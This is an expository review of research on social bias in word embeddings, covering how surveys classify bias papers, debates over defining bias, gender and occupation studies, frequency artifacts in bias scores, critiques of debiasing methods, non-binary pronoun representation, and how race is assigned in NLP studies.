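| Equal performance in a task | 8 |
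| Other kinds of projection | 4 |
| Causal influence | 1 |
| A mixture of these | 2 |

Projection is the largest family of measures in the poster's table, but only 18 of the 48 papers (38%) use projection of any kind, even counting both mixed papers. Only 12 rely on linear projection alone. The table therefore doesn't support the poster's conclusion that most social biases were measured by projection along one axis with two extremes, such as male and female.

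The scheme is useful because it shows that debiasing papers have different goals. One researcher wants "nurse" to be equally far from "he" and "she", and another wants a program to resolve "he" and "she" equally well. A method that achieves one goal may not achieve the other. Thirty-nine of the 48 papers used more than one measure, but Wang and Huh-Yoo found little evidence that the measures captured the same aspects of bias.

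They also describe when each method intervenes. Pre-processing changes the text before training, for instance by swapping male and female words. In-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing edits the finished vectors. These labels resemble those of Gupta and colleagues, but the clocks start at different points. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method edits finished vectors, so it is post-processing in the poster's terms. Gupta and colleagues list it under debiasing during training, because a language model can start its own training from the edited vectors. (They list it under fine-tuning too.)

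### By legal ground

Puttick and colleagues took their categories from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex, race, disability, age and sexual orientation, and less familiar ones such as genetic features, property and birth. They compared this list with the biases studied in the 32 papers they reviewed on languages other than English.

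Reviewers can identify subjects that nobody has studied by listing categories in advance, because categories drawn from the papers include only what has been studied. None of the 32 papers in the review considered property (such as home ownership) or birth (which the review links to nationality and citizenship). The review's table also has no row for genetic features, language, political opinion or membership of a national minority.

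These gaps come partly from how the categories are labeled. Three of the papers cover socioeconomic class, which is close to property. The larger reviews count 18 and 25 papers on nationality, so the gap on "birth" is specific to this small corpus. Genetic features may be missing for a better reason, since word vectors can only pick up stereotypes that are common in text.

A legal list also leaves things out. Puttick and colleagues mention single parents, whom the law doesn't protect as a group, and two of the papers they reviewed study physical appearance, which isn't on the list. They also point out that lawyers have criticised EU law for protecting people more strongly against discrimination by gender and race than by disability or sexual orientation. Research has similarly focused more on gender and race.

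### Embeddings as a fault and as an instrument

Most papers in these reviews treat bias in embeddings as a fault in the technology. Other researchers use embeddings to study society. They train them on text from a particular time or place and take the associations as evidence of what its writers believed. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) did this for the United States and checked the associations against census data.

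Papers that try to remove bias from embeddings and papers that use embeddings to study culture can do the same arithmetic, but their aims conflict. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) argues that embeddings are biased only because they accurately reflect a biased culture, so someone studying that culture rarely wants to debias them.

A measure may also be valid for one purpose and not the other. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, point out that showing that a test captures a model's bias does not show that it captures a society's. A historian has to worry about whose writing survived and got into the corpus, but an engineer who wants to know what a set of vectors will do in a program can ignore that question.

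Blodgett and colleagues excluded papers that use bias in language technology to measure bias in text or in the real world, such as the study of 100 years of stereotypes. Gupta and colleagues listed that study under ethnicity. The reviewers also disagree about work beyond embeddings. Ghosh and Wilson excluded a 2023 study of gender bias in fairy tales because it used language technology to analyse stories, but Gupta and colleagues listed it under gender.

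Such decisions can change any count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search finds 60 papers that treat bias as a fault, 45 of them on gender, and 20 that use it as an instrument, 8 of them on gender. Gender's share is 75% if the reviewer drops the second group and 66% if the reviewer keeps it. No review gives the real numbers. Reviewers who drop the instrument papers may also overlook a large literature with its own surveys. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) cites work on the ideology of parliamentary speeches and on the functions of city districts alongside papers on debiasing.

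### Two papers in every scheme

Two well-known papers show how much the schemes differ. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, changed how GloVe learns its vectors. They reserved one number in each vector for gender and tried to keep gender out of all the others. Training then minimises a total of three terms:

total = GloVe error + 0.8 × separation + 0.8 × leakage

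The GloVe error is the standard one. The separation term falls as the reserved number differs more between words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition. The leakage term rises when the remaining numbers of a neutral word, such as "doctor", lean along the gender direction. A user can later keep or delete the reserved number. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), an early review, counts this flexibility as an advantage of the method.

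May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, measured bias without removing it. They extended WEAT to sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into a vector, by putting the test's words into bland sentences such as "This is Katie" and comparing the sentence vectors. They also added tests for the stereotype of the angry Black woman and for a "double bind", in which people see women who succeed in typically male jobs as less likable than equally successful men. They tested seven encoders and found strong associations in several older ones but few in newer ones such as BERT.

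Blodgett and colleagues coded both papers themselves, and Gupta and colleagues list both in their appendix. The other placements below follow from the reviewers' rules.

| Scheme | Zhao and colleagues | May and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task (Blodgett and colleagues) | Static embeddings | Static and contextual embeddings |
| Motivation (Blodgett and colleagues) | Allocational harm, stereotyping, other representational harm | Vague |
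| Technique (Blodgett and colleagues) | Stereotyping | Stereotyping |
| Aim (Gupta and colleagues) | Debiasing during training | Measuring by distance |
| Measure of bias (Wang and Huh-Yoo) | Projection or equal task performance | Excluded, otherwise equal distances |
| Time of debiasing (Wang and Huh-Yoo) | In-processing | None |
| Legal ground (Puttick and colleagues) | Excluded, otherwise sex | Excluded, otherwise sex and race |
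| Fault or instrument | Fault | Fault |

Puttick and colleagues would exclude both papers because they cover only English, and Wang and Huh-Yoo would exclude the second because it has no debiasing method. The first is also harder to classify than it appears in the table. Zhao and colleagues tested a coreference program for gender bias, so under Blodgett and colleagues' rule the paper should also count toward coreference, although Blodgett and colleagues list it only under embeddings in their published example. The paper also fits two categories in the poster's scheme, and neither of the scheme's mixed categories combines those two.

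The "vague" in the second column comes from one sentence, in which May and colleagues write that biased embeddings implicate many systems in "scaling up social injustice". Blodgett and colleagues object that the sentence doesn't explain what the injustice is or how the systems contribute to it. But elsewhere in the survey they name the paper as one of the few whose techniques draw properly on research outside computing, because its tests come from work on Black women's experience and on women at work. The motivation column alone would make it look like one of the weaker papers.

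The last row is not clear-cut either. The study of 100 years of stereotypes used the bias in embeddings to examine history, but later papers treat its findings as evidence of a fault. May and colleagues cite it as evidence that embeddings are biased against women and Black people. Zhao and colleagues cite it too, and complain that work of this kind offered no constructive solutions.

### Does a paper have to define "bias"?

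Blodgett and colleagues' main criticism is that most papers never explain what they mean by "bias". They give three examples of findings that researchers have called racial bias. In one, African American names are closer to unpleasant words in an embedding. In another, a sentiment program gives different scores to sentences that contain such names. In the third, a program that detects toxic language rates tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first two involve text about Black people and the third involves text by them, and each could hurt different people in different ways. Blodgett and colleagues want every paper to say which behaviour is harmful, to whom and why, because they consider calling something biased inherently a moral judgment.

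Five years later, Ghosh and Wilson found that 155 of their 189 papers (82%) gave no definition. Of these, 61 offered examples instead, and 94 treated bias purely mathematically, for instance as the difference between the numbers of men and women in a set of images. Only three papers cited Blodgett and colleagues' advice as their reason for giving a definition.

The 82% figure holds only if a formula does not count as a definition. If it does, 128 of the 189 papers (68%) define bias and the 61 with examples do not. Puttick and colleagues were even stricter and looked for a normative definition, one that says what is wrong with bias. They found none in 32 papers. Of the two papers that came closest, one called bias an unfair regularity in the data and the model, and the other called it the opposite of fairness.

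There is a reasonable case for a purely technical definition of bias, because a formula is exact and other researchers can repeat the measurement. People who disagree about what a just society looks like can still agree on the cosine between two vectors. Researchers who measure a set of vectors also usually can't know which products will use them, so any statement about harm at that stage is partly a guess.

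Van der Wal and colleagues agree that harm can be judged only where a system affects people, and that treating groups differently is sometimes right, as when a program that detects heart disease takes a patient's sex into account. But they think measuring bias inside a model is still worthwhile, because it can help to explain bad behaviour and predict it in new settings. They also don't think the field has to agree on a definition of bias first. Psychologists have made progress on intelligence without an agreed definition, by treating it as something they can't observe directly and an IQ test as an imperfect measure of it.

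That comparison also shows why a formula alone is not enough to define bias. May and colleagues warn against concluding from BERT's low scores on their test that it has little bias. They say the test can detect bias but can't show its absence, and they found signs that it was unreliable. On BERT, the association of mathematics and art with gender was highly significant, while the nearly identical one for science and art was not. Their warning makes sense only if "bias" means something beyond the score, and van der Wal and colleagues ask researchers to say explicitly what that is.

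Ghosh and Wilson criticize mathematical definitions of bias, but their own view is close to one. They regard bias as a slant that can be good or bad, and want to keep it separate from harm. They give the example of a model that offers flu shots first to old people and young children, which is biased by age but fair. Both groups of reviewers think papers should define "bias", but Blodgett and colleagues would include harm in the definition.

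Ghosh and Wilson's separation seems more workable for embeddings, since the same vector can be harmless in one program and harmful in another. Authors still have to argue that there is harm, because a formula can't establish it. Zhao and colleagues' results show why. They compared ordinary GloVe vectors with their own and with vectors debiased by Bolukbasi and colleagues' method. Lower numbers mean less bias in every row.

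| Measure | Ordinary GloVe | Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | Zhao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average projection of job titles onto the gender axis | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.052 |
| Coreference score on stereotyped sentences minus score on reversed ones | 30.2 points | 15.7 points | 20.5 points |
| Stereotyped pairs chosen as the best match for "he" and "she" | 10.9% | 6.4% | 1.4% |

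Bolukbasi and colleagues' older method does best on the first two measures, and Zhao and colleagues' newer method does best on the third. Deleting the reserved gender number narrows the newer method's coreference gap to 16.1 points, almost the same as the older method's. On the 40 questions built from word pairs that Zhao and colleagues had not used as seed words, the newer method still chose the stereotyped pair least often, but its rate rose sharply to 15%. The rate was 20% for ordinary GloVe and 27.5% for the older method.

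All three measures are precise, but they give different results for which vectors are less biased. The second row matters most for a program that resolves pronouns. The third is relevant to someone who needs vectors that still distinguish "waiter" from "waitress" without pairing "doctor" with "nurse".

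## What has the work on gender covered?

Most papers on gender in word vectors address one of four questions: which job titles lie closer to words for women or for men, which other words do, which training texts the pattern comes from, and whether debiasing removes it. Almost all of them compare only women and men.

### Jobs

Occupations are the most common topic. Of the 58 papers in Ghosh and Wilson's review that study gender alone, 37 examine its links with occupations. *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) covers 176 papers on gender bias, 38 of which measured it with job titles. Jobs suit this research because governments publish figures on how many women and men do each one, and researchers can compare these with the gender associations in the vectors. For American jobs, the paper that introduced WEAT found a correlation of 0.90 between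 the two.

The same check gave a weaker result for twentieth-century Japan. Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, trained a separate set of vectors for each year from 1900 to 1998 on text from Japanese books and magazines. They scored each word by its closeness to female terms minus its closeness to male ones. Words for work and politics moved away from the female terms before 1945 and toward them afterwards. Words for the home showed no significant change. The timing fits the reforms of the Allied occupation, when women first voted (1946) and a new law prohibited unequal pay (1947). But the collection includes only works whose copyright has expired, and the amount of text drops sharply in 1945. A change in which authors are included could therefore look like a change in attitudes.

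Across 18 occupations, the Japanese scores had a correlation of only 0.364 with women's share of the jobs. Vectors like these may be good enough to show broad trends, but they are a poor guide to how people saw any particular job.

Some researchers want to use word vectors where statistics are scarce. *Detecting gender bias in Arabic text through word embeddings* (Mourad, Abu Salem and Elbassuoni, 2025) adapted WEAT and DirectBias to Arabic and applied them to occupations in news archives and Wikipedia, partly because the Middle East has few economic statistics on women. The scarcity that would make vectors most useful as a substitute for a census also leaves the least data to check them against.

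*Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* is broader but less detailed. It appeared online in January 2026 but uses data from 2018. The researchers trained separate word vectors on tweets from US states and from 99 countries, then compared the biases in them with 5 American and 18 international measures of gender gaps. Some of the biases correlated with wider gaps. With that many comparisons, a few correlations would look strong by chance, so the overall pattern is more informative than any single one.

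### Science, family and character

In the original WEAT tests, the vectors also linked men with careers, mathematics and science, and women with family and the arts. Later papers have reused these tests so often that the tests are now a standard benchmark. Their main weakness is their short word lists, some with only eight words. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) therefore replaced the attribute words with much longer lists from LIWC, a set of dictionaries that psychologists use to sort words by theme. In its vectors, the words near male names were not clearly more or less positive than those near female names.

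That result is less surprising given that stereotypes of women are often flattering. Rozado even found that positive words were closer to feminine terms than to masculine ones. In their survey of research on gender bias, Stańczak and Augenstein distinguish hostile sexism from benevolent sexism, which sounds complimentary. Their example is "attractive", which can harm women if it displaces associations with words such as "professional". A test of pleasant against unpleasant words can't detect this kind of bias, so a score near zero is weak evidence that the vectors represent women and men alike.

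Studies of culture have looked more directly at character and appearance. *The Cinderella Complex* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used word vectors to analyse 7,226 books, 6,087 film synopses and 1,109 film scripts. It found that the stories make women's happiness depend on men, while the words surrounding male characters are about adventure. *Gender differences in body dissatisfaction* examined two international surveys of adolescents. It used vectors trained on Wikipedia to measure how strongly each country links women with their looks, which helped explain why the gap in body dissatisfaction between girls and boys is wider in some countries than in others.

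### Frequency, grammar and meaning

All of these studies begin with a stereotype and look for it. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, instead scored large parts of the vocabulary and looked at what turned up on each side. They used two sets of English vectors trained on web pages, GloVe from 2014 and fastText from 2017. The score for a word w compares it with eight female words F ("she", "daughter") and eight male words M ("he", "son"):

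score = (mean cosine of w with F − mean cosine of w with M) / (standard deviation of all 16 cosines)

A positive score means that the word is closer to the female words. Common words turned out to be mostly on the male side.

| Most frequent words | Closer to male words in GloVe | Closer to male words in fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 65% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 57% |

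Caliskan and colleagues interpret this as direct evidence of a "masculine default" in everyday English, but there is good reason to doubt that it is direct. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia five times. This kept each word's frequency the same but made its neighbours meaningless, which removed any stereotypes from the text. When they trained new vectors on the shuffled text and measured gender bias with the same 16 words, frequent words still leaned male, with large effect sizes for words that occur more than about 10,000 times.

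Their explanation is that vectors encode how common a word is as well as what it means. "He" occurs more than three times as often as "she" in Wikipedia, so the vectors of other very common words resemble that of "he" partly because those words are also very common. The 2022 study divides its scores by the standard deviation and Valentini and colleagues do not, but dividing by a positive number can't change a score's sign. This distortion would also produce a decline like the one down the GloVe column of the table, from 93% to 55%. It is unknown how much of the 77% the distortion accounts for, because the shuffling experiment used Wikipedia and the 2022 study used web pages.

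*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) varied the number of times "he" appears in the training text and kept "she" almost constant. In GloVe, more uses of "he" pushed frequent words toward the male side and rare words toward the female side, whether people consider those words masculine, feminine or neutral. The effect was large enough to reverse the ranking of some words.

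Valentini and colleagues suggest counting words directly, without vectors:

score = log (share of words near female terms that are w / share of words near male terms that are w)

If "sewing" made up 2 in every 10,000 words near female terms and 1 in 10,000 near male terms, its score would be log 2, or about 0.69. This score did not clearly depend on word frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout. However, it misses words that never appear near "she" but share many neighbours with it, and finding those words is the main reason for using vectors.

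The same caution applies to *Based on billions of words on the internet*, a study of more than 630 billion English words, which reports that people use "person" and "people" in ways that favour men over women. Each of its three experiments was repeated, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But "people" is a very common word, and if its frequency distorts the measure, repeating the experiments wouldn't remove the distortion.

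The 2022 study's claims about grammar are shakier. Its abstract says that the words most associated with men are typically verbs and those most associated with women typically adjectives and adverbs. In fact most of the words on both sides are nouns. These are the counts among the 10,000 most frequent words on each side:

| | GloVe, female side | GloVe, male side | fastText, female side | fastText, male side |
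|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 7,819 | 7,844 | 8,581 | 8,109 |
| Verbs | 769 | 594 | 482 | 613 |
| Adjectives | 857 | 495 | 570 | 524 |
| Adverbs | 133 | 45 | 55 | 69 |

Verbs and adverbs are more common on the female side in GloVe but on the male side in fastText. Only the result for adjectives holds in both sets of vectors, and it also holds for shorter lists of the top 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 words. The researchers suggest that writers add more description when they mention women because they treat men as the norm.

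The results on meaning are stronger. Caliskan and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent words with at least a medium-sized association with men, and the same number for women, and had a program sort each list into eleven groups of similar words. The male list had groups for engineering, large technology companies, sport, religion and war. The female list had groups for beauty, cooking, fashion, and health and relationships, as well as two groups of sexual profanities and pornographic terms. Those two groups included words such as "girls", "Mom" and "teen" because they often appear near sexual terms on the web. Word frequency can't easily explain why cooking is on one list and engineering on the other.

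Finally, the researchers compared their scores with people's ratings of nearly 20,000 words. Words on the female side were rated slightly more pleasant (a correlation of 0.09), and words on the male side were rated as suggesting more control over a situation (0.19). Both correlations are statistically reliable because there are so many words, but they are too weak to predict a word's gender score from its rating with any confidence.

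### The articles behind a bias score

If text is the source of these associations, some texts should contribute more than others. Marc-Etienne Brunet and colleagues worked out how to identify them in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. They define a document's contribution as a difference:

contribution = bias of the original vectors − bias of vectors trained without the document

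Retraining the vectors once for every article in a newspaper archive would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how removing each article would change them. They subtracted the article's word pairs from the counts that GloVe learns from, then used a statistical technique called influence functions to approximate how far each vector would move. To make this fast enough, they held some of GloVe's other numbers fixed, which lets a program update each word separately. The program then has to update only the few dozen words that the bias test uses.

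They tried this on 20 years of *New York Times* articles, using the WEAT test to measure how strongly science and arts terms were associated with male and female terms. The effect size was 1.14 before any articles were removed. When they removed batches of articles and retrained the vectors, the changes in bias closely matched their estimates (r² of at least 0.985). Across all their experiments, 38 of the 40 batches picked out by the method changed the bias significantly, compared with 2 of 36 randomly chosen batches.

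Removing 0.07% of the articles reversed the effect, so that science became associated with female terms. The method was not designed for word2vec, but removing the 10,000 articles it selected as adding most to the bias, less than 1% of the archive, also reduced the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11. Scores on analogy puzzles did not noticeably change.

Most of the influential articles affected the score as one would expect. Many of those that raised it were about male scientists and engineers, including several obituaries and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences. Those that lowered it included interviews with female doctors and scientists and an article headed "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". That article is about discrimination, but the vectors reflect only its use of words for women near words for science. A newspaper could therefore lower its WEAT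 score by reporting more often on discrimination against women in science.

Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's position depends on few occurrences, so a handful of articles can move it a long way, and WEAT gives it the same weight as a common word. Brunet and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this to manipulate a score. The experiment is equally good evidence that documents differ in their influence and that the test is fragile, but it does not show that 0.07% of the *New York Times* is responsible for its sexism.

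### What debiasing leaves behind

Most debiasing methods change the vectors rather than the text. The best-known criticism of these methods is *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which examines the two described earlier, by Bolukbasi and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. Both reduce a word's projection onto the gender axis. Gonen and Goldberg agree that they do this well, but argue that the axis only indicates bias and that most of the bias is elsewhere.

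For example, suppose each vector has three numbers, for gender, care and sport. "Nurse" is (−0.28, 0.96, 0) and "coach" is (0.28, 0, 0.96). Neutralising removes the gender component and turns them into (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Neither word now leans toward "he" or "she". But if most care words used to lean female and most sport words male, anyone who knows that can still work out which way each word leaned. In a real embedding, neutralising removes one direction out of 300 and leaves the similarities between most pairs of words almost unchanged.

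To measure the gender bias that remained after debiasing, Gonen and Goldberg removed words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and recorded how strongly each remaining word was associated with one gender before debiasing. They then ran several tests on the debiased vectors.

In the first, they took the 500 words that had leaned most male and the 500 that had leaned most female, and had a program split them into two groups by similarity alone. In the second, they trained a classifier on the former gender of 1,000 strongly leaning words and had it predict the former gender of another 4,000. Guessing would score about 50% in both. They also checked whether words that used to lean male still had many neighbours that used to lean male.

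| Test | Before Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | After | Ordinary GloVe | Zhao and colleagues' vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words grouped with others of the same former gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Former gender predicted correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of former lean with neighbours' gender, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, job titles only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

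After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg also repeated the three WEAT tests on career, mathematics and science. They used first names instead of words like "she" because the debiasing methods handle those words well. All three associations remained statistically significant in both sets of debiased vectors, though one was only barely significant (p = 0.0467).

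They think this matters because discrimination in practice rarely depends on the word "she". A program trained on past hiring decisions might learn to mark down a few words that are common on women's résumés. If the vectors keep such words close together, the program will mark down the others too, even if it never sees an applicant's gender.

The figures exaggerate the problem in one way. Gonen and Goldberg's tests use the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, and many of these differ in subject as well as in stereotype. The top of the female list includes "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the top of the male list includes "rookie" and "training camp". Any useful embedding would group words about clothes and babies separately from words about sport. A method that mixed them up would pass the tests but make the embedding useless for most other purposes. Perhaps no debiasing method can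 pass while women and men appear in text about such different subjects.

Their conclusion still stands, because they need to show only that the information is recoverable, and accuracies of 88.88% and 96.53% are far above chance. The tests don't measure how often a program in use would recover it, so anyone who wants to rely on debiased vectors for a hiring tool would have to test the tool itself.

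A more recent criticism is that the same methods also remove too much. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) points out that they apply the same fixed change to every sentence, so they treat a harmful stereotype the same way as information that a sentence needs, such as the gender of a particular person. Both criticisms can be true, since the methods erase one direction completely and barely change the others.

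### Two genders in nine papers out of ten

The word lists behind all these results cover only men and women. Stańczak and Augenstein name this as the first of four limitations of the field. (The others are that most work is on English or a few other major languages, developers seldom test new models for bias, and papers use narrow definitions and lack common baselines.) Stańczak and Augenstein also distinguish four things that researchers call gender. Grammatical gender is a class of nouns. Referential gender is how a speaker identifies someone, as with "she". Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "father". Social gender covers roles, expression and identity. Computing papers mostly work with the first three and treat gender as having two values, but their conclusions about bias are usually meant to apply to social gender.

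Devinney and colleagues quantified this by reading 126 papers, collected in mid-2020 from the bibliographies of two earlier studies, and then a random sample of 50 from the 85 suitable papers they found for 2020 and 2021. Other reviewers have since counted the same thing in other areas of research.

| Review | Papers on gender | Papers that treat it as binary |
|---|---|---|
| Devinney and colleagues, first round | 126 | 118 (94%) |
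| Devinney and colleagues, second round | 50 | 41 (82%) |
| Ghosh and Wilson | 151 | 138 (91%) |

Seven of the eight other papers in the first round gave no indication of how they understood gender, and nearly all the papers that did give one treated it as binary. About half the papers in both rounds did not define gender. At the first round's rate, 47 of the 50 papers in the second round would have treated gender as binary, and the actual number was only six lower. Ghosh and Wilson's figure, for a corpus that runs to January 2025, is higher, so it does not suggest that the improvement continued. Research on speech technology is similar. *Beyond the binary* (2024) found a binary definition in 86% of 107 papers, with the first signs of a change in 2023.

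The share of researchers who admit the problem has changed more. In about a fifth of the papers in Devinney and colleagues' first round, researchers acknowledged that gender is not binary and then used a method that assumed it was. In the second round, they did so in about a third. Of Ghosh and Wilson's 138 papers that treat gender as binary, 114 (83%) mention this as a limitation. Some conferences now require a section on limitations, which probably explains part of the rise. Researchers' usual excuse is that existing datasets label only men and women, and those who build new datasets then use the same labels so that results will be comparable.

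There are respectable reasons to compare only women and men. Caliskan and colleagues say they do so because researchers have validated the methods for that comparison, while methods for other genders are at an early stage. A study of sexism against women also needs a comparison with men. The binary design seems fair for such questions, but it becomes a problem when researchers claim to have measured or removed "gender bias" in general.

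Treating some words as gendered by definition can also introduce errors. Zhao and colleagues' list of such words includes "uterus" and "testosterone", which ties gender to bodies and leaves out many transgender people. Bolukbasi and colleagues' results include "she" is to "ovarian cancer" as "he" is to "prostate cancer" as an appropriate analogy. Some paired words aren't equivalent in ordinary usage, since "spinster" is an insult and "bachelor" is not.

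Another difficulty is that the bias axis has only two ends, so a word like "nonbinary" can only go somewhere between them. The axis also puts "table" and every other word unrelated to gender in the middle, so a projection of zero can't distinguish a word for people who are neither men nor women from a word that isn't about people.

The reviews may slightly overstate how often the field treats gender as binary. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) notes that papers on bias against people whose gender doesn't match the one recorded at birth tend to be labeled LGBTQIA+ rather than "gender bias", so a reviewer who searches for "gender bias" can miss them. Including these papers would lower the percentages, but it would also confirm that the two groups of researchers work separately.

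### Why "xe" gets a poor vector

The fullest study of how word vectors represent non-binary people is *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021), by Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues. They began with a survey of 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI. For each of three language tasks, more than 84% could think of ways that errors might harm non-binary people, and respondents considered machine translation the most harmful. A common worry was misgendering, where a program refers to someone by the wrong gender. The sample was tiny and all but two respondents were white, so the survey is more useful for identifying possible harms than for estimating how common they are.

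In one study, researchers looked at pronouns in the English Wikipedia, including "xe" and "ze", which some people use instead of "he" or "she". They trained GloVe vectors on the same text and listed the words nearest to the pronouns.

| Pronoun | Occurrences | Some of the nearest words |
|---|---|---|
| he | over 15 million | his, man, himself |
| she | 4.8 million | her, woman, herself |
| they | 4.9 million | their, them, but |
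| xe | 4,500 | xa, gtx, xf |
| ze | 7,400 | ya, gan, zo |

The vectors for "xe" and "ze" are useless for representing the pronouns. Training improves a word's vector using the contexts in which the word appears, and "he" has more than 3,000 times as many contexts as "xe". In Wikipedia, "xe" is also usually the name of an organisation, and "ze" is usually a Polish word. Each spelling has only one vector, so it mostly reflects these other uses.

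"They" is as frequent as "she", but most of its uses are plural, so its single vector describes groups of people. Training on more text of the same kind would not help, because it would add more plural uses than singular ones.

Dev and colleagues also tested words such as "transman" and "nonbinary". On the WEAT, words for binary genders were closer to pleasant words than these words were, with a score of 0.916. These words also had almost no link with any occupation. The cosine similarity between "doctor" and "nonbinary" was 0.037, compared with 0.809 for "man" and 0.791 for "woman". "Transman" and "transwoman" had neighbours such as "dishonest" and "unkind".

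Dev and colleagues conclude that job stereotypes matter less for non-binary people and that negative portrayal and absence matter more. The claim about portrayal and absence is plausible, and it is a good argument against simply extending the tests made for women and men. The claim about job stereotypes is less certain, because words too rare to have acquired a reliable position would also have cosines close to zero for every job. The WEAT score has a similar weakness, because a few documents can easily move a rare word. It also puts all non-binary genders in one group, which Dev and colleagues themselves warn against.

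Researchers have looked for better text. The Non-Binary Wiki uses these words as pronouns, but Dev and colleagues found that it consists mostly of short biographies, largely about Western people, with little variety in their sentences. Devinney and colleagues report a similar problem in their earlier work on news. Their category for people who were neither men nor women filled up with mixed groups of men and women, so they had to collect another corpus.

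Contextual embeddings ought to do better with "they", since its vector can change with the sentence. Dev and colleagues tested this by giving BERT pairs of sentences. The first sentence used a possessive pronoun for a named person ("Alex went to the hospital for their appointment"), and the second had a blank for a pronoun. BERT chose the matching pronoun 86% of the time for "he", 79% for "she" and 52% for "they". It never chose the matching pronoun for "xe" or "ze", which the researchers attribute to neither word being in BERT's vocabulary.

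## What has the work on race, ethnicity and nationality covered?

There is much less research on race in word vectors than on gender. Like the gender research, it tends to compare two groups, usually Black and white Americans. Researchers often represent the groups with lists of first names. A few have extended the methods to three or more groups, but others dispute what the resulting scores mean.

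### Seventy-nine papers on race

Field, Blodgett and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Race, Racism, and Anti-Racism in NLP*, searched the ACL Anthology for papers containing "race", "racial" or "racism". They found 165, but many barely dealt with the subject. For example, 37 used racism only as a label for abusive language, and 30 mentioned race only as motivation, related work or future work. They dropped such papers and classified each of the remaining 79 by a single task and a single aim.

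| Task | Papers | Detecting bias | Debiasing | Analysing text | Other aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive language | 21 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Social science and social media | 20 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Text representations | 13 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Text generation | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Education, law and health | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ethics and bias in general | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Core language tasks, such as parsing | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
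| Total | 79 | 22 | 8 | 18 | 31 |

The survey's "Text representations" row covers word embeddings and language models. It has only 13 papers, all from 2019 or 2020, but they include 9 of the 22 that look for bias. One of the two that analyse text traces antisemitic language in France from 1789 to 1914, so the survey's category of race is fairly broad.

The survey's count of 13 papers on race in word vectors is lower than the total because it includes only papers in the Anthology. It leaves out Caliskan and colleagues' tests of African American names and the study of 100 years of ethnic stereotypes, though the survey discusses both. Field and colleagues found no papers on race in coreference resolution or machine translation, although Blodgett and colleagues had counted papers on bias in both.

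They also observe that researchers who look for racial bias in language technology usually find it. That is some evidence that the bias is widespread, but results showing no bias may be harder to publish.

### How researchers assign race

Field and colleagues distinguish between the race people say they are, the race others see them as, and the race they believe others see them as. These can differ for the same person, so there is no list of correct labels. Their survey records how each paper assigned race and which groups it compared. A paper that used two schemes counts twice, for a total of 47 schemes.

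| How the paper assigned race | Schemes | Black and white only | Four or more groups | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 11 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Explicit words, such as "black" and "white" | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Alignment with US census groups | 9 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| People's own answers | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| A program's prediction | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| External or public sources | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Crowd workers' judgments | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
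| Total | 47 | 20 | 13 | 14 |

The survey's text says that most papers use only Black and white as categories. In its table the figure is 20 out of 47 (43%), which makes this the most common choice but not a majority.

The method seems to affect which groups get studied. Five of the six schemes in which people described themselves had at least four groups, often including "mixed" or a write-in box. None of the schemes based on names had that many groups. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because a researcher who needs a list of names has to choose the groups in advance.

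The census row mostly reflects one collection of tweets. A program sorted the tweets by how closely their language matched the language of areas with different census populations. The collection's creators said it was not meant for inferring anyone's race. Nine papers used the collection or its program.

Explicit words such as "Black" and "white" avoid some of this guesswork, but they also name colours, and a static embedding gives each word only one vector for both meanings. Names don't have that problem, which may be one reason they are so common in tests of word vectors.

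### What a list of names leaves out

Six of the 11 surveyed papers that use names take them from the WEAT. Some of those names come from the original IAT study, which used names that introductory psychology students judged more likely to belong to white or to Black Americans. Later papers reuse the names without discussing whether those students' judgments are a suitable standard, or mentioning that Caliskan and colleagues dropped some African American names for being too rare.

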